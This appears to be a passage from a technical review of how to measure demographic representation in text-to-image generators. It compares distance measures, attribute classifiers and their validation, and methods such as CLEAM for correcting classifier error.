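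Percentages like these don't show how large FD was before or after the change. A fall in FD from 0.40 to 0.20 and one from 0.02 to 0.01 are both reductions of 50%, but only the first would be visible to someone looking at the faces. The researchers do give FD values for a side experiment on computer-drawn shapes, where the attribute was a red or blue floor. FD fell from 0.468 to 0.002, from a clear majority of red floors to almost perfect balance. For faces, the improvement may be within the classifier's measurement error. Teo and colleagues, who calculated it differently, put the relative improvement for gender at 2.35%, below the smallest error (4.98%) they found when they tested four classifiers on GAN faces.

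### Other ways to measure the gap

Nothing about the problem requires squaring the gaps. Teo and Cheung compared FD with several alternatives:

- **L1** averages the absolute gaps. Half their sum is the total variation distance.
- **Wasserstein distance** is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the proportion moved times the distance it moves.
- **Specificity** sorts the generator's shares from largest to smallest, then subtracts a weighted average of the others from the largest. Equal shares score 0.
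- **Information specificity** is a mixture, half L1 and half specificity.

Unlike L1, L2 is larger when the same total gap is concentrated in fewer groups. For example, with four groups and equal targets, one generator might split its images equally between two groups and omit the other two, while another puts 75% of its images in one group and divides the rest equally among the other three. The absolute gaps add up to 1 in both cases, so the L1 distances are equal. The L2 distance is 0.500 for the first generator and 0.577 for the second, because squaring gives larger gaps more weight.

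Teo and Cheung tested which distance is least affected by the attribute classifier's mistakes. They simulated a generator by drawing CelebA photographs in known proportions. They ran a classifier on the photographs, calculated each distance from its outputs, and compared the result with the distance calculated from the known proportions. They started with two groups defined by gender, then added black hair, smiling and a fringe one at a time to make 4, 8 and 16 groups. In each sweep, they varied the proportions from only one group to equal shares. The scores in the table are normalised, and each entry is an average error, so lower is better.

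| Test | L2 (FD) | L1 | Wasserstein | Specificity | Information specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.085 | **0.028** | 0.036 |
| Only one group present | 0.211 | **0.188** | **0.188** | 0.234 | 0.227 |
| Sweep, 2 groups | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Sweep, 4 groups | 0.088 | **0.062** | **0.062** | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| Sweep, 8 groups | 0.139 | **0.080** | **0.080** | 0.173 | 0.154 |
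| Sweep, 16 groups | 0.176 | **0.116** | **0.116** | 0.203 | 0.190 |

With two groups, every distance has the same error because, after normalising, each equals the difference between the two shares. The choice of distance therefore doesn't matter for a gender score with two groups and an equal target.

With four or more groups, L1 has the lowest error in every sweep. Teo and Cheung attribute this to its linear scale, which amplifies noise less than squaring does. The error of every distance grows with the number of groups, but the classifier's accuracy also falls, from 98% with two groups to 66% with sixteen, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the increase.

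L1 and Wasserstein agree to every digit. This is expected if all groups were treated as equally far apart, because the Wasserstein distance is then the total variation distance. It becomes a different measure only when the groups have an order. Suppose a generator produces too many young people, by 20 percentage points. If middle-aged people are missing, the surplus has to move one step, and the distance is 0.2. If old people are missing, it has to move two steps, and the distance is 0.4. L1 and L2 each give the same score in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is arguably the better choice for age, though it requires deciding how far apart the age groups are.

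Specificity has the smallest normalised error when groups have equal shares, as they should in the output of a well-balanced generator. This is partly due to the normalisation, which divides each measure's error by that measure's maximum value. In one example with eight groups, the raw errors were 0.022 for L1 and 0.025 for specificity. Dividing by the maximums, 0.219 for L1 and 1 for specificity, changed the errors to 0.098 and 0.025 and reversed the order.

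A measure that overlooks real imbalances can also achieve a low error at equal shares more easily, and specificity overlooks some serious ones. Its weights, as the paper defines them, fall to zero for the smallest share, so a generator that omits one of four groups and divides its images equally among the other three scores 0, a perfect result. Specificity also sorts the shares first and ignores which group each belongs to, so a generator with 93% women would match the pilot target perfectly. Teo and Cheung tested only equal targets, where sorting does no harm.

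They found that no distance was best in every case and recommended information specificity as a compromise, reasoning that real generators are rarely at the extreme. Most later papers have not followed this recommendation. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* and d'Audiffret and colleagues both use the plain Euclidean distance. This is probably no loss, given the blind spots of specificity. L1 looks like the stronger alternative because it had the lowest error in the sweeps and is easy to interpret.

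The table omits Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another. With target shares t and generated shares p, it is Σ t · log(t / p). If the generator never depicts a group, p is 0 for that group and the divergence is infinite. Teo and Cheung left it out for this reason, and because it isn't symmetric. For the 90/10 generator and an equal target, it is 0.511, but swapping t and p gives 0.368.

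Swapping the two distributions avoids an infinite divergence when the target is equal shares, but not when the target contains a zero, as it would for players in a men's tournament. A group can also be missing from a batch by chance. If a group makes up 2% of a generator's output, a batch of 100 images will contain none of its members about 13% of the time, so the divergence could be infinite for one batch and modest for the next. KL is sensitive to a missing group, which barely changes the other distances, but it is too sensitive to give a usable score.

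### The worst gap over many groupings

Multi-group proportional representation (MPR), the score for combinations of attributes from the last section, is more general than FD, which needs a fixed list of groups.

Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, developed it for image search, where the question is whom a search engine shows for a query such as "a photo of a programmer". Jung and colleagues adapted it to text-to-image models. Instead of a list of groups, the evaluator chooses a class C of functions. Each function c in the class gives every image a number, for example +1 if it shows an older woman and −1 if it doesn't. The score is the largest gap between the generated images and the reference that any function in the class can find:

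MPR = max over c in C of | average of c over generated images − average of c over reference images |

(Where the class is infinite, the maximum is strictly a supremum.) What the score measures depends entirely on the class.

| Class of functions | What MPR then measures |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no function per group | The largest gap for any single group |
| Linear functions of the attributes, with weights of total length at most 1 | The Euclidean distance between the average attributes of the two sets |
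| Decision trees that use up to ℓ attributes | Twice the total variation distance, for the worst choice of ℓ attributes |

FD is a special case of the second row. If each image's attributes are listed as 1 for its group and 0 for the others, the average of those lists is the list of group proportions, and the distance between the averages is FD.

The third row follows from a short argument by Jung and colleagues. A decision tree on ℓ two-valued attributes sorts images into 2^ℓ combinations and gives each one +1 or −1. The gap is largest when the tree gives +1 to every combination that the generator overproduces and −1 to every one that it underproduces. The gap is then the sum of the absolute differences between the generator's proportions and the target's, which is twice the total variation distance. The evaluator calculates this sum for each choice of ℓ attributes and keeps the largest.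 For gender alone and an equal target, the result equals the normalised FD, which is 0.8 for the 90/10 generator.

Decision trees also show which attributes are responsible for the distance from the target. For "a portrait photo of a terrorist", Jung and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.48 with one attribute and 0.79 with three, and the highest-scoring tree used male, Indian and Middle Eastern. Part of the increase is automatic, because the deeper trees include all the shallow ones and so the maximum can't fall. But an FD on gender would not have measured ethnicity, and a single number over all combinations would not have shown which combinations were responsible.

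Linear functions are easier to compute but detect far fewer differences. The generator in the last section that produced only young women and older men has the same average gender and the same average age as a balanced one, so every linear function of those two attributes gives a gap of 0. The results of Oesterling and colleagues seem to show this weakness. They used MPR to select 50 images per query from a set of labelled faces, aiming for equal numbers in ten combinations of gender and race. Ordinary search returned 21.2% Indian men and 2.8% Indian women. Their method returned exactly half women and exactly 20% of each racial group, but the combinations ranged from 7% to 13%, where the target was 10%. One would expect this pattern from linear functions, the class used in the paper's main experiments.

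Richer classes need more images because a maximum over many functions picks up chance gaps, so even a generator that matches its reference perfectly gets a score above 0. Jung and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks with more images and grows with the complexity of the class. They tested this on pictures of chief executives, treating the score from 5,000 images as the truth and repeating estimates from fewer images 30 times. The largest error fell as the number of images rose, and it was larger for deeper trees. The worst gap found can also reflect the classifier's mistakes, and theirs was right about race only 77% of the time.

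Scores from different function classes aren't comparable, and papers don't always state which class they used. Jung and colleagues report an average gender score of 1.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 over a group of occupations. With decision trees and a balanced reference, the highest possible gender score is 1, so their result must come from another function class or another scaling.

MPR is the better choice when several attributes matter together, when the evaluator doesn't know in advance which combination will be worst, or when the target exists only as a collection of images rather than a list of percentages. It also works without discrete groups, when each image is described only by a list of numbers. MPR adds little for one attribute with a few groups, because a table of the proportions with FD or total variation contains the same information and is easier to check.

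## Choosing and validating the attribute classifier

All the distances in the last section are computed from the classifier's labels. Before computing them, an evaluator has to choose a classifier and measure its accuracy for each group on the kind of images it will label.

### Four kinds of classifier

The traditional choice is a network trained on labelled photographs to recognise one attribute. Teo and colleagues trained four standard image networks on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. They used 80% of the photographs for training and held back the rest, with equal numbers from each group in every part of the split. Testing a network on the held-back photographs measures how often it is right about each group. But every new attribute needs its own labelled photographs, and accuracy varies with both the attribute and the network. ResNet-18 was correct for about 97% of faces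 when classifying gender, but only about 86% when judging whether a face was young. VGG-16, an older network, was correct for only 80.1% of female faces.

Researchers can use a ready-made face classifier instead of training their own. FairFace, a network trained on the balanced photograph collection of the same name, predicts the gender, race and age group of each face. DeepFace, a free software package, makes similar predictions. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used FairFace and tested it on standard sets of photographs, where its accuracy was 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. The age errors fell in neighbouring groups.

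These tools usually detect a face before classifying it, so images with no detected face are excluded. In the same audit, prompts for a fearful person had the most excluded images, because several generators often drew people covering their faces with both hands. The researchers replaced the excluded images with new ones, so their proportions describe only faces that the software could detect.

CLIP needs no labelled photographs at all. It is a network trained on images and their captions, with one part for images and one for text. Each part turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. Using such a network as a classifier without further training is known as zero-shot classification. Teo and colleagues did it for gender in four steps:

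1. They gave the text part two prompts, "A photo of a female" and "A photo of a male", and kept the two lists of numbers.
2. They gave the image part a generated face, which produced another list. (Stable Diffusion had made some images in colour and some in grey, so they converted everything to grey beforehand.)
3. They computed the cosine similarity between the image's list and each prompt's list. If the lists are treated as arrows, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is larger when they point in similar directions.
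4. They took the prompt with the higher similarity as the label.

If CLIP gave a picture a similarity of 0.24 to the "male" prompt and 0.27 to the "female" prompt, the label would be female. Classifying a new attribute requires only new prompts, such as "A photo of a face smiling" and "A photo of a face not smiling". However, this method assigns one of the labels to every picture, even a picture of a chair. CLIP also comes without validation photographs for the attribute, so the evaluator has to find some.

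A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Mucher and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for each person's "apparent race/ethnicity" and allowed one of five answers: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. A vision-language model is the most flexible option because the evaluator can define the groups in a sentence and add an answer for unclear cases. But the provider of a commercial model can change or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the audit exactly.

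Two members of the team checked Gemini by labelling 300 of the images themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini, so Gemini agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement was weaker for the Hispanic category, at only 0.463 among all three.

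Several of these options classify gender accurately enough on clear, front-facing portraits that an evaluator can choose among them by cost and convenience. Their accuracy differs more for race, so the evaluator should choose by measured accuracy on the categories the audit needs.

### Accuracy for each group

Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can measure different group proportions. Suppose classifier A correctly labels 95% of women and 95% of men, while classifier B correctly labels 90% of women and all men. Both are 95% accurate on a balanced test set. If a generator produces women and men equally often, A's errors cancel and it measures 50% women, but B measures 45%. Average accuracy also depends on who is in the test set. B would be 99% accurate on a test set with 90% men.

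Published checks are often too small to estimate the classifier's accuracy for each group. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of gender stereotyping in text-to-image models, one author compared DeepFace's labels with their own judgement on 50 of the 8,100 images and agreed on 48. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 86% to over 99%. DeepFace had labelled 76.4% of the images male, so a random 50 would include only about 12 labelled female, far too few to estimate the accuracy for women.

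The paper acknowledges the small sample and the single reviewer. It argues that only implausibly large errors could make a balanced output look 76.4% male. The arithmetic supports this, since even a classifier that never mislabelled a man would have to mislabel 53% of women. But the check is too limited to validate results near an equal split. For 16 of 80 combinations of occupation and model, the measured share was within 9.8 percentage points of 50%, and the paper treats those results as only indicative.

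### From photographs to generated faces

Most accuracy figures come from photographs, but the classifier has to label generated images, which can have odd lighting, smoothed skin or distorted features. Testing whether the accuracy carries over requires generated images labelled by hand. Teo and colleagues' GenData, a collection of hand-labelled images from StyleGAN2, StyleSwin and Stable Diffusion, can be used for this test.

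The table compares how accurately the networks classify gender in CelebA-HQ photographs and in faces generated by the two GANs. Each cell gives the accuracy for female faces, then for male faces.

| Network | Photographs | StyleGAN2 | StyleSwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7%, 98.3% | 94.0%, 98.4% | 95.7%, 96.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.2%, 97.6% | 92.8%, 98.2% | 94.4%, 98.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.8%, 97.5% | 94.8%, 98.5% | 95.6%, 97.7% |
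| VGG-16 | 80.1%, 91.9% | 81.5%, 92.2% | 80.4%, 92.4% |

Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between photographs and generated faces, both for gender and for black hair. VGG-16 had trouble with female faces in both cases. But a small change in accuracy can be a large relative change in the error rate. ResNet-18 mislabelled 3.4% of men on StyleSwin faces, twice its rate on photographs.

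This test also favoured the classifiers, because both GANs were trained on CelebA-HQ, the source of the classifiers' training and validation photographs. The generated faces therefore closely resembled those the classifiers were trained on.

Stable Diffusion was a harder test because it learned from images collected across the web. Teo and colleagues classified its images with CLIP and used CelebA-HQ as a substitute validation set, on which CLIP correctly classified 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. On the hand-labelled Stable Diffusion images, it correctly classified 99% to 100% of women and 97% to 98% of men, depending on the prompt. CLIP misclassifies men more often than women, while ResNet-18 misclassifies women more often. As a result, on the same StyleGAN2 faces, CLIP labelled slightly more faces as women than the human judges did, and ResNet-18 labelled fewer than the judges did.

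The results support using accuracies measured on photographs when the attribute is easy to see and the photographs resemble the generated images. Teo and colleagues warn that these accuracies could mislead if the match is poor, and they advise against ambiguous attributes. GenData leaves out the hardest images, because Teo and colleagues discarded those that the judges had labelled unidentifiable, about 3% of the GAN images and 1% of the others. The classifiers seemed to assign the discarded images to either group at random, with low confidence.

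### A test on newer generators

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, tested three classifiers on images from FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their method changes the apparent race and gender of each person in a group image separately. They scored it with FairFace's labels, so they wanted to know how reliable those labels were.

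The researchers took the correct labels from the prompts instead of from human judges. Each prompt asked for a group of two to four people of the same race and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". The prompts covered every combination of two genders and four races (white, Black, Asian and Indian). The researchers kept only the images in which a detector found the requested number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

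| Classifier | Accuracy, race | No usable answer, race | Accuracy, gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

"No usable answer" means the classifier chose a category outside the four, such as Middle Eastern or Latino/Hispanic. The researchers dropped these categories because earlier work found classifiers often confuse them with other groups. CLIP could choose only among the four races. If unusable answers count as errors, they make up more than half of the race errors for both FairFace and DeepFace.

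The classifiers also agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but for any number of raters) of 0.94 for both race and gender. This agreement adds little, although the researchers present it as an independent check. Classifiers that are each right about most faces have to agree on most faces, and any mistakes they share would raise the agreement further.

The main problem is that these faces may be easier to classify than those in a normal audit. A prompt for "Black women" pushes the generator towards typical examples, with the features that most clearly mark the group. A prompt for "a nurse" names no group, so it may produce faces that people would find hard to classify. It may also produce people who look Latino or Middle Eastern, groups the test didn't deliberately include.

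In two studies, human labellers had more difficulty with race than with gender. Two annotators of the synthetic faces in *SynPAIN* (2025) identified the intended gender and age every time, but the intended race 93.0% and 90.5% of the time. In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026), coders recorded the apparent gender and race of figures in videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. They agreed on gender for every figure but on race for only 68% (kappa 0.53), and the study dropped race from its analysis. It suggests that the many biracial and ethnically ambiguous figures were the likely cause of the disagreement.

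The two studies used different media, coders and perhaps categories, so the gap can't be due to the prompts alone. Still, the high accuracies for gender probably hold for neutral prompts, while the 95% accuracy for race is better treated as an upper limit.

Treating the prompt as the correct label can also count the generator's mistakes as the classifier's. If FLUX draws a white woman when the prompt asks for an Indian one, and FairFace labels her white, the test records an error by FairFace. The test may instead overstate CLIP's accuracy, because both generators use CLIP's text encoder to interpret prompts, so the image and the label may reflect the same associations about how Indian women look. Human labels for the same faces would separate these effects.

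The published accuracies are also averages over the groups. If the test set has equal numbers of women and men, DeepFace's 92.7% for gender could mean about 93% for both, or 100% for men and about 85% for women. The second case would distort a measured proportion much more.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also took the correct labels from the prompts. Because its main comparison was between emotions, it tested FairFace separately on 4,000 faces for each emotion, a check that other audits could copy. Accuracy was at least 97% for each gender in every emotion, so the higher share of men in images prompted with negative emotions is unlikely to come from FairFace misclassifying sad or frightened women as men.

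### What the labels mean

Generated people have no identity, so the labels describe only how they look to viewers. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* therefore calls faces "male-coded" or "female-coded", and *Newer Is Not Fairer* describes its labels as a proxy for perceived gender presentation.

This causes trouble when the target comes from official statistics, because people usually report their own race and gender in a census or labour survey. The evaluator then compares how pictures look with how people describe themselves. The two mostly agree for gender but often differ for Hispanic origin, since, as Mucher and colleagues point out, Hispanic people can have any appearance. Suppose 30% of a town's residents call themselves Hispanic, and strangers would take a third of them for white. A representative set of portraits would then have a measured Hispanic share of 20%, even with a classifier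 that judged appearance exactly as people do.

Real classifiers add their own errors. In Mucher and colleagues' check, 59% of the disagreements over Hispanic labels were between Hispanic and White, and 33% were between Hispanic and Asian. Gemini applied the Hispanic label more often than either human labeler did, so it probably overstated the Hispanic share.

Evaluators can merge the categories that a classifier confuses. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others" after FairFace did poorly on Indian and Latino photographs. The researchers then asked 19 people to label faces, and they were 89% to 97% accurate on white, Black and Asian faces but often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern ones with one another. A better classifier might not solve this, because the faces alone may not contain enough information. Merging loses detail,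 as it did for Maluleke and colleagues. With "Others" as a single group, the audit can't show that a generator never draws Indian people. Merging also makes audits harder to compare, since some keep the categories apart. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, for example, kept Indian as a separate group.

Most gender classifiers label every face as a woman's or a man's, including androgynous faces. Teo and colleagues warn that labelling by a few facial features can misclassify people who don't fit traditional ideas of how women and men look. Human labellers and vision-language models can use a third category, but official statistics rarely provide a target proportion for it. An evaluator can at least report how many images the labellers couldn't assign to either gender.

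Skin tone avoids some of these difficulties because it can be measured from the pixels. Older studies often used the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and which distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. Mucher and colleagues used a network to find the skin in each image, averaged its colour and converted the result to CIELAB, a colour system in which lightness runs from 0 to 100.

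Among the images that Gemini labelled Black, the average skin lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen-4 Fast. Generators with the same share of Black people could therefore depict them with very different skin tones, and a race classifier would miss the difference. Skin tone is most useful alongside race labels, because lighting and shadows also affect the measurement and there is no census of skin tones to supply a target.

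### An audit that assigns no identities

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid labelling generated people. They argue that such people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, that appearance can't determine either, and that building fixed categories into datasets and models can contribute to harm.

Their method identifies which prompts produce images similar to a given image. They combined four gender phrases, including "non-binary person", with 17 ethnicity phrases to make 68 prompts, and generated 2,040 images with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. A network that answers questions about images turned each image into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm used these lists to group the images into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated images for 146 professions and found which cluster each one belonged to.

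The largest region held 40.1% of the profession pictures. Its original images came mostly from prompts for white men or for white people of unspecified gender. This shows a strong concentration without labeling any individual picture as showing a white man.

A proportion needs a category to count, and Luccioni and colleagues returned to gender categories when they compared the generators with labour statistics. They grouped the regions in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases. In the fifth of professions with the most women, women held 86.8% of the jobs. For those professions, the grouped regions contained 83.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 56.3% of those from DALL·E 2. They also counted gendered words in automatic captions, but a captioning model assigns a gender when it writes "man", even if no researcher does.

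The reply is right about the group-proportion criterion. Some of the "woman" regions also contain images from prompts for non-binary people, so 56.3% isn't a share of women and doesn't measure the same thing as the 86.8%. An evaluator also can't correct it for errors, because region assignments have no ground truth from which to build a confusion matrix. The method is better suited to comparing the variety of different generators' images without deciding in advance which groups exist. To test a generator against a target, an evaluator has to accept categories and state that they describe appearance.

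### A validation procedure

The most useful images to label are a random sample of those generated for the audit. Photographs and images generated from prompts that specify demographics are good for rejecting weak classifiers early, but they don't show how the chosen classifier handles the ambiguous faces that neutral prompts produce.

The number of images matters for each group separately. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a group's accuracy.

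| Labelled images of the group | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±4.3 points |
| 500 | ±2.6 points | ±1.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±1.4 points |

About 500 labelled images per group is a reasonable aim. With 100, an evaluator can hardly distinguish an accuracy of 91% from one of 99%. But if a group makes up 5% of the output, finding 500 members by random sampling means labelling about 10,000 images.

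Sampling separately from each label the classifier assigns can reduce the number of images people need to check, but the evaluator then has to weight the results. Suppose the classifier labels 10% of the images female and 90% male, and people check 500 of each. They find that 485 of the "female" images and 25 of the "male" ones show women. Each checked "male" image represents nine times as many generated images as each checked "female" one. With that weighting, 9.7% of all generated images are women labelled female and 4.5% are women labelled male, so the classifier is right about only 68% of women. Without it, the evaluator would calculate 485 of 510, or 95%.

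The whole check can then run as follows:

1. Write down the groups and how to recognise them, and include "can't tell" as an answer.
2. Draw the sample, at random or by the classifier's answer, and record how likely each image was to be chosen.
3. Have at least three people label every image without seeing the classifier's answer, and take the majority label.
4. Run the classifier exactly as in the audit, including any face detection, cropping or conversion to grey.
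5. Tabulate the human labels against the classifier's answers for each generator, and for each prompt or condition that the audit compares.

The evaluator should publish the tables as counts, because readers need the counts, not just an average, to calculate accuracies and margins of error. The evaluator should also report the classifier's version, the wording of any prompts or questions given to it, the agreement between the labellers, and the number of images with no detectable face or no majority label, including how many of these the classifier assigned to each group.

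## How classifier errors distort the proportions, and how to correct them

An evaluator can use the classifier's accuracy on each group to calculate how far the measured proportion will be from the true one, then reverse the calculation to get a corrected proportion. The arithmetic is simple, but the evaluator only has estimates of those accuracies, often from photographs rather than generated images.

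### The error formula

The images that a classifier assigns to group 0 include correctly labelled members of group 0 and mislabelled members of group 1. Members of group 0 make up p*₀ of the output, and the classifier is right about a fraction α₀ of them. Members of group 1 make up the remaining 1 − p*₀, and it wrongly assigns a fraction 1 − α₁ of them to group 0. The expected measured proportion is therefore

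p̂₀ = p*₀·α₀ + (1 − p*₀)(1 − α₁)

Teo and colleagues base their correction on this formula. StyleGAN2's faces are 64.2% women according to the human labels. With ResNet-18's accuracies on photographs, the formula gives a predicted share of 0.642 × 0.947 + 0.358 × 0.017 = 0.614. With the classifier's accuracies on the generated faces, the prediction is 0.609. The classifier measured 0.610.

The formula can also be written as a straight line:

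p̂₀ = (1 − α₁) + (α₀ + α₁ − 1)·p*₀

The constant, 1 − α₁, is the measured share of group 0 when the generator never produces that group. The slope, α₀ + α₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that gives the same mix of answers for both groups.

### Scores that are too low, and a zero in the wrong place

If the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, its errors pull every measured proportion towards one half. With 90% accuracy on each group, J is 0.8, so the classifier measures a 90/10 generator as 82/18. This lowers the generator's FD from 0.566 to 0.453, while a balanced generator's FD stays at 0.

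Teo and Cheung observed a related "pinching effect" in their simulations. As classifier accuracy fell, FD dropped for generators that produced only one group and rose for balanced ones. They attribute this to less accurate classifiers being closer to random guessing. That explains the drop but not the rise, since equal error rates leave a 50/50 split unchanged. The rise must come from unequal error rates or from chance variation, which can only raise FD when its true value is 0.

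Unequal error rates do more damage because they move the point that scores as fair. Setting p̂₀ to 0.5 and solving for the true proportion gives

p*₀ = (α₁ − 0.5) / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

VGG-16 classified 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men correctly, so its measured shares are equal when the true share of women is 0.419 / 0.720 = 0.582. A generator that produces 58.2% women therefore gets a perfect FD of 0 against an equal-shares target. The table applies the error formula to four generators.

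| True share of women | Share measured by VGG-16 | True FD | Measured FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.153 | 0.566 | 0.491 |
| 0.500 | 0.441 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.582 | 0.500 | 0.116 | 0 |
| 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.566 | 0.324 |

A developer who adjusted a generator until it got a perfect score with VGG-16 would stop at 58% women, after rejecting a balanced version along the way. The generators with 10% and 90% women are equally far from the target, yet one scores 0.491 and the other 0.324.

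Teo and colleagues came close to producing a false zero in an experiment. They simulated generators from CelebA photographs, as Teo and Cheung had done, and used a classifier for the attribute "young" that correctly classified 74.9% of one group and 85.2% of the other. The first group's measured share was 0.450 when the groups were equal and 0.510 when that group made up 60%. By FD, the 60/40 generator (0.014) therefore looks much fairer than the balanced one (0.071).

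### Running the reference set through the same classifier

The original form of FD, in which the classifier also measures the target proportions in a reference set, avoids the false zero. Both measurements contain the constant 1 − α₁, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

p̂₀(generated) − p̂₀(reference) = (α₀ + α₁ − 1) × [p*₀(generated) − p*₀(reference)]

With two groups, the measured FD is then the true FD multiplied by J. With VGG-16 and a balanced reference set, the generators with 10% and 90% women would both have a measured FD of 0.407, which is 0.72 times the true FD.

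Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that the classifier's proportions for two sets of images match if and only if the true proportions do. This holds for any number of groups, provided the confusion matrix is invertible and the error rates are the same on both sets. An evaluator can therefore use the uncorrected proportions to test whether a generator meets its target.

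Scaling by J also preserves ratios, so a method that halves the true FD halves the measured one, apart from sampling noise. Percentage reductions are therefore safer to compare than raw scores, which will differ for the same generator if two papers use different classifiers. With three or more groups, there is no single scaling factor, because the classifier may confuse one pair of groups more than another.

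The reference set must also have the target proportions. If the target comes from labour statistics, an evaluator can build such a set by sampling labelled photographs in the required shares. This works only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on those photographs as on the generated images.

### The size of the error on hand-labelled images

The table shows the errors Teo and colleagues found in estimates of women's share of the hand-labelled StyleGAN2 faces (true share 0.642). The corrected shares come from their method, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement).

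| Network | Average accuracy | Measured share | Relative error | Corrected share | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97% | 0.610 | 4.98% | 0.638 | 0.62% |
| ResNet-34 | 95% | 0.596 | 7.17% | 0.634 | 1.25% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96% | 0.607 | 5.45% | 0.637 | 0.78% |
| VGG-16 | 86% | 0.532 | 17.13% | 0.636 | 0.93% |

The relative errors in the measured shares understate the effect on a fairness score. The best classifier in the table measures a share of 0.610, which is 3.2 percentage points too low, but the resulting FD is 0.156 instead of the true 0.201. This understates the imbalance by more than a fifth. VGG-16 gives an FD of 0.045, which understates it by more than three quarters.

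Average accuracy was a poor guide to the error. For black hair on the same faces, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 were both about 88% accurate, but their errors were 6.84% and 11.98%. VGG-16 had the lowest accuracy of the four networks (84%) but the smallest error (6.22%), because it often labelled other hair as black, which made up for much of the black hair it missed.

A very accurate classifier can still produce a large relative error in the measured proportion of a small group. CLIP was about 98.7% accurate on gender, but for the Stable Diffusion prompt ending in "an individual" it measured 20.3% women where the judges found 18.6%. The difference is only 1.7 percentage points, but the relative error is 9.14%. Most of the images showed men, so labelling 2–3% of the men as women was enough to cause this error.

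### CLEAM step by step

CLEAM solves the error formula for the true proportion.

1. Measure α₀ and α₁ on labelled validation images.
2. Draw 30 batches of 400 generated images and record the share of each batch that the classifier assigns to group 0.
3. Compute the mean of those 30 shares, m, and their standard deviation, s.
4. Compute the point estimate, (m − (1 − α₁)) / (α₀ − (1 − α₁)).
5. For a 95% interval, replace m in that formula with m − 1.96·s/√30, then with m + 1.96·s/√30.

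For ResNet-18 and the StyleGAN2 faces, m was 0.610. The corrected proportion is

(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.593 / 0.930 = 0.638

The uncorrected interval, 0.602 to 0.618, did not contain the true value of 0.642. Applying the same formula to both endpoints gives an interval of 0.629 to 0.646, which contains the true value.

The batches matter only for the interval, because the mean of 30 equal batches is the share among all 12,000 images. (The paper also derives a theoretical variance for each batch, but adds a covariance term that should be subtracted. The correct variance is just p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/n, where n is the number of images in the batch. The mistake doesn't affect the results, since CLEAM uses the observed spread of the batches.)

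For gender, the correction cut the average error over the four networks from 8.68% to 0.90% on StyleGAN2 and from 8.23% to 1.07% on StyleSwin. In the simulation with the "young" classifier, it cut the average error from 17.63% to 0.68%.

Some of the published corrections do not follow from the published inputs. For gender on StyleGAN2, the formula gives 0.630 for ResNet-34 and 0.626 for VGG-16, but the table lists 0.634 and 0.636. The error for VGG-16 would then be 2.4% instead of 0.93%, which is still a large improvement on 17%.

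### More than two groups

With more groups, the same reasoning gives one equation per group. Let A be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the classifier assigns a member of group j to group i. Then

A·p* = p̂, so p* = A⁻¹·p̂

Suppose a classifier has these error rates, which are invented for illustration:

| Classifier's answer | True group White | True group Hispanic | True group Asian |
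|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Hispanic | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Asian | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the generator's true proportions are 50% White, 30% Hispanic and 20% Asian, the classifier will measure 57.1%, 21.4% and 21.5%, so the Hispanic share will look about the same as the Asian share. An evaluator who knows the classifier's confusion matrix can solve the three equations and recover the true proportions.

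The matrix is hard to measure. For seven racial groups, it contains 42 separate error rates, and small groups supply few images for estimating them. If the classifier can't tell two groups apart, their columns in the matrix are identical and the equations have no unique solution. If it can barely tell them apart, the solution is unreliable. According to *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), inverting the matrix might amplify slight errors in it. Merging the two groups makes the calculation stable. Teo and colleagues give the matrix form for three groups but tested CLEAM only on attributes with two groups.

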